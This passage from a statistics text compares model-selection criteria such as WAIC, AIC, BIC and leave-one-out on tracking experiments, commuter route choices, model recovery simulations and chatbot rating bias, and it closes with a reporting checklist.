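The experiments recorded position 60 times a second, and the models assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the last. Straub and Rothkopf call this a simplifying assumption. The state of the muscles and attention probably carries over between steps, which are only 17 milliseconds apart. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the correlation is still 0.35 after a sixth of a second, and 1,000 steps estimate an average only about as precisely as 53 independent ones.

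They expect the assumption to make WAIC values larger than they would be under a more realistic noise model, but not necessarily to change the ranking. Using whole trials as units helps because the variance penalty can then reflect correlation between steps, as it did for whole commuters. For a parameter whose score behaves like a simple sum of this noise, the trial-level effective number of parameters would be about 19 instead of 1. AIC would still count it as one parameter and would therefore penalise the larger models much less. With only a modest number of trials, however, variances that large may make WAIC unreliable.

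A larger penalty is only a partial fix, because correlated noise may favour one candidate over another. The subjective actor model allows for a belief that the target has its own velocity, which makes simulated movements overshoot and then correct over several steps. If people's movements are correlated for purely physical reasons, this model may be able to reproduce the pattern while the bounded actor model cannot. According to the fitted subjective model, two of the three people assumed a velocity component, although the target's motion had none. They may have held that false belief, or the fitted component may instead account for correlated noise in the hand.

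One check supports the belief-based explanation. Straub and Rothkopf simulated tracking from the fitted models and measured how the response velocity followed the target velocity at different delays. The subjective actor's pattern correlated with the real one at 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter's. Hand noise unrelated to the target should largely average out of this measure, so the subjective actor probably captures something real about people's responses. But these figures compare the largest model with the smallest, so they do not show that beliefs are needed in addition to effort.

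A direct test would give every model the same correlated movement noise, estimate its strength, and recompute the scores. Straub and Rothkopf say they know of no computationally straightforward way to do this within their framework. A rougher check would keep only every sixth recorded position and adjust the model to steps of a tenth of a second. If the subjective actor's lead over the bounded actor then disappeared, correlated noise would be the likely explanation.

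### Predicting a condition nobody fitted

In the second experiment, three people followed a target with a finger while a motion tracker recorded the position. The target's movements varied in size across five conditions. WAIC was best for the subjective actor in two people and for the bounded actor in the third.

Straub and Rothkopf also fitted the models to four of the conditions and scored them on the fifth. The subjective actor had a higher held-out log-likelihood than the other models and gave more consistent estimates of how precisely people saw the target. This is a harder test than WAIC with trials as units, which estimates how well a model would predict new trials from the same five conditions. Here the model must predict behaviour when the target moves by different amounts than in the conditions used for fitting.

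If the two belief parameters had only fit quirks of particular conditions, they should have made predictions worse in a new one. Their success there is better evidence for the subjective actor than another large Akaike weight would be. It does not rule out correlated noise, which could be similar in all five conditions and so carry over to the fifth. It also does not overturn the result for the third person, who may have had accurate beliefs about the target. Three participants are too few for either method to show how common such people are.

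A third data set, in which one human, two monkeys and a marmoset followed moving patterns with their eyes, also favoured the subjective actor.

The three people in the first experiment had also taken a standard test of how precisely someone sees position, in which they judged which of two briefly shown blobs was further to one side. This provides an independent measurement to compare with the models' estimates of visual uncertainty. The original paper reported that, in the five conditions with higher contrast, the subjective actor's estimates were on average 1.20 times those from the standard test, and the Kalman filter's were 1.73 times. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, found that their code had multiplied the standard measurements by √2 when it should have divided by it. The corrected ratios are 2.39 and 3.46.

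The error did not affect the models fitted to the tracking data, so the WAIC values are unchanged. The subjective actor's estimates are still closer than the Kalman filter's to the independent measurements from the standard test, but they are more than twice as large as those measurements rather than nearly equal. At the lowest contrast, the ratio is 4.40. Standard tests of vision also give different results from one another, which may explain part of the gap. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that, at low contrast, people may also stop trying to follow a target they can still see, or take longer to process what they see. None of the four models includes either possibility.

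## Deciding which criterion to follow

In the Tower of Hanoi study, AIC and BIC ranked the same fits differently because AIC, like WAIC and leave-one-out, estimates predictive accuracy, while BIC approximates the marginal likelihood. BIC is also consistent if the list of candidates is fixed, at least one of them contains the true behaviour, and the models are regular. Consistency means that the probability of selecting the true model approaches one as the record grows. If several candidates contain the true behaviour, BIC eventually selects the one with the fewest parameters.

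### The price of consistency

Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to add one feature, and let z be its fitted weight divided by its standard error. AIC keeps the feature if z² is above 2, and BIC keeps it if z² is above log n. Because BIC's threshold rises with n, it eventually excludes every irrelevant feature, but it also excludes relevant features whose effects are small for the size of the record.

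The table shows both consequences under the parabola used to derive AIC. The loss is the expected shortfall in log score over n new decisions, relative to the ideal weights, at the true weight where that shortfall is largest.

| Decisions | AIC keeps an irrelevant feature | BIC keeps an irrelevant feature | Worst loss, AIC | Worst loss, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16% | 1.4% | 0.82 | 1.75 |
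| 40,000 | 16% | 0.11% | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| 4,000,000 | 16% | 0.01% | 0.82 | 4.26 |

Always including the feature would lose 0.5 on average. AIC's worst loss stays within a fixed multiple of that, while BIC's grows without limit.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proves that in regression, any consistent criterion has a worst-case prediction error that shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate. Averaging models by their posterior probabilities does not achieve that rate either.

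The conflict has little effect on forecasts, because a loss of 1.75 over 400 decisions lowers the typical probability of the chosen road by less than half a percent. If one feature set has a fixed advantage per decision, its lead exceeds both penalties once there are enough decisions, and AIC and BIC then agree. They disagree when the improvement per extra weight lies between their penalties, as it does for the commuters. In that case, an analyst who only wants forecasts can follow AIC or leave-one-out with little risk. The choice matters more for someone who wants to claim that commuters care, or don't care, about scenery.

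### Can leave-one-out support a simple model?

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) show in *Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection* that leave-one-out gives a simple model only limited support, even with unlimited data that match the model perfectly.

Their point applies to a choice between a scenic road and a plain road that are otherwise alike. In the simple model, commuters ignore scenery and take each road half the time. The flexible model gives the scenic road an unknown probability, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. If exactly half of n choices are scenic, the flexible model gives a left-out scenic choice a probability of (n/2)/(n + 1), slightly below one half. A left-out plain choice gets the same probability. The simple model's total leave-one-out log score is therefore higher by n × log((n + 1)/n), or about 1 for any large n.

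| Decisions | Leave-one-out lead of the simple model | Lead converted to a weight | Odds from the marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 16 to 1 |
| 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 160 to 1 |

Once the flexible model's estimate of the probability is close to one half, the two models make almost the same predictions. Leave-one-out measures only the difference in predictions, so it cannot build up evidence that a weight is exactly zero. This is the strongest argument for the marginal likelihood, because many scientific hypotheses claim that something has no effect.

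In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection"* (2019), Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues reply that the true model is rarely among the candidates. They also object to how Gronau and Wagenmakers use leave-one-out, and argue that analysts should stop trying to base the decision on a single number. Their strongest point is that the marginal likelihood can give one candidate a probability close to one even when every candidate is wrong. The two equally good non-nested sets described earlier are an example, since after 40,000 decisions chance alone typically separates their log-likelihoods by tens of units.

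Leave-one-out and the marginal likelihood can disagree when the observed rate is close to one half. If 50.5% of 40,000 choices are scenic, leave-one-out favours the flexible model by about 1 in total log score, while the marginal likelihood favours the simple model, which fixes the rate at one half, by about 22 to 1. If the true rate is 50.5%, the simple model is false, but using it lowers the expected log score by only 0.00005 per decision.

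The reply is more persuasive for records of everyday behaviour. Scenic roads also tend to be quieter or narrower, so if the reward omits noise and width, the ideal scenery weight will almost never be exactly zero. An exact zero is more believable in an experiment that randomises everything else about the two roads. An analyst who takes the possibility of an exact zero seriously should compute the marginal likelihood with a defensible prior instead of relying on BIC.

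Merkle also doubts that selecting the true model is a relevant test when no true model exists. He quotes Browne (2000), who described the aim of cross-validation as finding the model with the smallest overall discrepancy for a given sample size. He also cites Navarro's (2019) warning that all these scores can distract researchers from whether any of the models helps solve the scientific problem.

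### Model recovery

The most useful check is to test the criteria on simulated records for which the analyst knows the right answer.

1. Fit every candidate feature set to the real record.
2. Take one fitted reward, solve for its soft-optimal policy, and simulate the same number of decisions by the same number of people on the same road network.
3. Refit all the candidates to the simulated record with the same software settings, and compute every criterion.
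4. Repeat this about 100 times for each fitted reward, and count how often each criterion selects the feature set that generated the data.

The counts below are invented, but they are close to what large-sample theory predicts for the commuters. Set A contains time and turns, and set B adds hills, traffic lights and scenery.

| Generator | Criterion | Selects A | Selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AIC | 89 | 11 |
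| A | Leave-one-out | 88 | 12 |
| A | BIC, n = 400 | 100 | 0 |
| B | AIC | 18 | 82 |
| B | Leave-one-out | 19 | 81 |
| B | BIC, n = 400 | 83 | 17 |

BIC selects A for all 100 records that A generated, but also for 83 of the 100 that B generated. Its selection of A for the real record is therefore weak evidence that the extra features don't matter, although selecting B would have been strong evidence that they do.

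The disagreement between the criteria is also informative. In the real record, AIC favours B and BIC favours A. AIC selects B whenever BIC does, because BIC's penalty is larger. The observed combination therefore occurs in 11 of the records from A and in 82 − 17 = 65 of those from B.

These figures overstate how often AIC and BIC recover set B, because B's fitted weights include some chance variation. Three useless weights would improve the fit by 3 points on average, so a better estimate of B's real improvement is 6 points rather than 9. Shrinking the extra weights to match would lower AIC's recovery of B from 82% to about 66%, and BIC's from 17% to about 7%.

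The simulated commuters also behave exactly as the model assumes. In a harder test, each commuter would have personal tastes for hills, lights and scenery that average zero across the population. If these differences double the variance of the score, AIC selects B in about 39% of records instead of 11%. If the goal is to predict the choices of new commuters, selecting B would be a mistake, because the extra features would not improve those predictions on average. The analyst has to decide what counts as the right answer before running such a test.

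For two feature sets, 100 records per generator require 400 fits. This is quick for most linear rewards but slow when every fit needs posterior sampling. Fewer simulations make the recovery rates noisier. A rate of 76% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 records and 9 with 25.

### Published recovery tests

Solomyak and colleagues used this procedure to validate BIC for their learning models before relying on it. The pages of psychometrics journals contain more systematic tests, though of models without planning. Jung and Templin (2024), in *Evaluating WAIC and PSIS-LOO for Bayesian Diagnostic Classification Model Selection*, simulated students answering a 28-question test that measured three skills. They compared three models of how skills affect the chance of a correct answer:

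- CRUM, in which each mastered skill helps separately
- DINA, in which a student needs every skill that the question measures
- LCDM, a general model that contains both of the others

The simulation study varied the number of students, the quality of the questions and the prior, with 25 data sets for each combination. WAIC and PSIS-LOO had identical counts in every condition. The totals below add up the counts across conditions.

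| Generator | LCDM selected | DINA selected | CRUM selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCDM | 281 | 0 | 19 |
| DINA | 0 | 280 | 20 |
| CRUM | 1 | 0 | 299 |

The two criteria selected the generating model in 860 of 900 data sets. The rate rose from 91% with 500 students to 96% with 1,000 and 100% with 2,000.

These results may be too optimistic for reward features. LCDM has 28 more weights than CRUM, all of them useless when CRUM generates the data. An AIC-like criterion would select LCDM only if those weights improved the fit by more than 56 points, which happens by chance about once in 800 data sets. It would select a single useless feature if it improved the fit by more than 2 points, which happens by chance far more often. Good recovery in a comparison with many extra weights is therefore weak evidence of good recovery in a comparison that adds only scenery.

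Jung and Templin recommend DIC when the true model is complex. In their simulations, DIC recovered LCDM 286 times out of 300, compared with 281 for each of the other two criteria. This small difference is weak evidence for preferring DIC, given its known problems with redundant parameters.

### Comparing simulated and real behaviour

Model recovery tests whether a criterion can distinguish between the candidate models. Even when recovery succeeds, every candidate may describe real people poorly, so the analyst should also compare behaviour simulated from each fitted model with the observed behaviour.

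In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) used AIC and BIC to compare a standard reinforcement-learning model with active inference, in which people value information as well as reward. In the task, a first choice makes one of two second choices more likely to follow. Both criteria favoured active inference in two of the four data sets. In the other two, BIC favoured active inference, while AIC slightly favoured reinforcement learning or was evenly split.

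The simulations revealed shortcomings in the models that the scores alone did not show. In the data sets where the criteria disagreed, people tended to repeat a first choice after a good outcome. Reinforcement learning reproduced this tendency, but active inference did not, even though it had the better BIC score. Where the criteria agreed, active inference better reproduced how people combined outcomes with their knowledge of the task, but it only partly reproduced their apparent information-seeking.

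### Two rewards with the same policy

Data from the recorded environment cannot answer some questions. Suppose every road in a town has a speed limit of 60 km/h and no congestion, so each kilometre takes one minute. Commuters choose between a 10 km northern route and a 14 km southern route. One feature set contains only time and the other only distance.

With a weight of −0.175 per minute or per kilometre, both rewards give the northern route a probability of 0.67. They also give every decision the same score, and the two feature sets have the same number of parameters, so AIC, BIC, WAIC and leave-one-out tie however many trips the commuters make. With matching priors, the marginal likelihoods are equal too.

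Now the town replaces the southern route with a 14 km bypass that takes 8 minutes.

| Reward | Probability of the northern route before | Probability of the bypass after |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Distance | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A planner who used the wrong reward would badly misjudge traffic on the bypass. More data from the old roads cannot solve this identifiability problem, because it would not show which feature set is right.

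How much the choice of criterion matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences must be correct if IRL is used to understand what someone wants, but need not be if it is used only to imitate behaviour.

### Good prediction of the wrong quantity

The same problem can occur when a model predicts the recorded data well but the analyst cares about something the data don't directly show. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, studied this problem with simulated ratings of chatbot answers. Dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, so the share of positive ratings understates the share of good answers.

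One study grouped 10,232 answers into 18 topics and treated scores from the language model GPT-4 as the truth. By those scores, about 62% of the answers were good. The study's simple model assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. A richer model lets those rates differ and uses prior information about typical rates.

| Model | Estimated share of good answers | Error in percentage points | Leave-one-out score |
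|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 36.4% | 26.1 | −134.66 |
| Richer | 54.8% | 7.7 | −133.59 |

The richer model predicts better by only 1.07, which is within one standard error of zero. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 40 positive ratings and 60 negative ones. We would expect these counts if 40% of the answers were good and 10% of all users left a rating. We would also expect them if 80% of the answers were good, and 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users left a rating. Predictive accuracy therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

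Morandi and Viswanathan state that the simple model sometimes has the better leave-one-out score while missing the true quality. In the one comparison they publish, the more accurate model scores slightly better, so it doesn't show this. It also doesn't support their broader claim that leave-one-out and WAIC will, on average, favor the wrong model in such problems. The near-tie suggests that the scores provide little evidence for either model.

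The richer model succeeds because its prior assumes that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones. In the simulation without that difference, the richer model's error was 12.5 points and the simple model's was 0.8. Prior information can help choose between models that fit the data equally well, but the conclusion then depends on how accurate that information is.

A commuting study could have the same problem if people turned on the tracking app mainly for scenic drives. A reward could predict the recorded drives very well and still overstate how much commuters value scenery on ordinary mornings.

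### Testing in a changed environment

If two rewards tie on the old roads, the analyst can distinguish them by observing choices where their predictions differ. The analyst fits both feature sets to the old record, fixes the weights, and scores both feature sets on the new choices. Refitting first would fit each reward to the behaviour it should be predicting.

If the time reward is right, its log score at the bypass junction will exceed the distance reward's by an average of 0.136 per decision. The per-decision differences have a standard deviation of 0.52, so about 60 independent decisions would give the time reward a lead of two standard errors. Those 60 decisions would be more useful for distinguishing the two rewards than a million decisions on the old roads.

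People may choose less consistently on unfamiliar roads, which would pull both sets of probabilities towards one half. The analyst can allow for this by giving both rewards the same free rationality coefficient in the new environment. The time reward would still predict that most commuters take the bypass, while the distance reward would predict that most avoid it.

Solomyak and colleagues built such a change into their experiment. People learned about images in pairs and later chose between images they had never seen together. Someone who had learned each image's own value could make these choices easily, but someone who had learned only which image was better within its original set could go wrong, because a poor image may have looked good beside worse ones.

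People chose the better image in 87% of familiar pairs and 83% of new ones. Simulations of a model that learned only relative preferences reached 66% on the new pairs. A model that learned only values predicted no drop in accuracy, but people's accuracy fell by 7 points for images they had learned in small sets. Only the model with both kinds of learning reproduced all the main patterns. But Solomyak and colleagues fitted their models to both the learning and test choices. Fitting only the learning choices and then predicting the test choices would have been a stricter check.

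When an experiment is impossible, a natural change such as a road closure or a new toll can serve the same purpose. The test is convincing only if the candidates predict different responses to the change. A closure that lengthens every route equally would not distinguish time from distance.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recompute the comparison or judge how a different choice would affect it. Reporting only that all Pareto k values were low is not enough. Merkle simulated 200 groups of 50 people and made the variation within half of the groups up to four times as large as in the rest. He then fitted a 20-parameter model that ignored the difference. In the most extreme case, every Pareto k was still in the good range, but the effective number of parameters had risen above 20 and the standard error of the leave-one-out score had grown from 282 to 1,717. The low k values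 meant that the estimate was numerically sound, but the increases in the other two numbers came from a problem with the model.

The checklist below includes invented entries for the commuters.

| Item | What to state | Commuters |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of observation | What leave-one-out removes, and whether the score is for the same people or new ones | One decision; new trips by the same people |
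| n | The value in BIC and the reason for it | 400 decisions by 20 people; shared weights |
| Parameter count | The number and how the analyst obtained it | 2 for A and 5 for B; rank of the Fisher information |
| Difference in scores | The total of the pointwise differences, its standard error and the scale | B leads by 1.5 on the log scale; standard error about 3 |
| Diagnostics | The largest Pareto k, p_loo beside the parameter count, and the number of posterior draws | Largest k 0.2; p_loo 2.1 for A and 5.3 for B; 4,000 draws |
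| Feature sets tried | Every set that the analyst fitted, including those dropped early | 2, both planned in advance |
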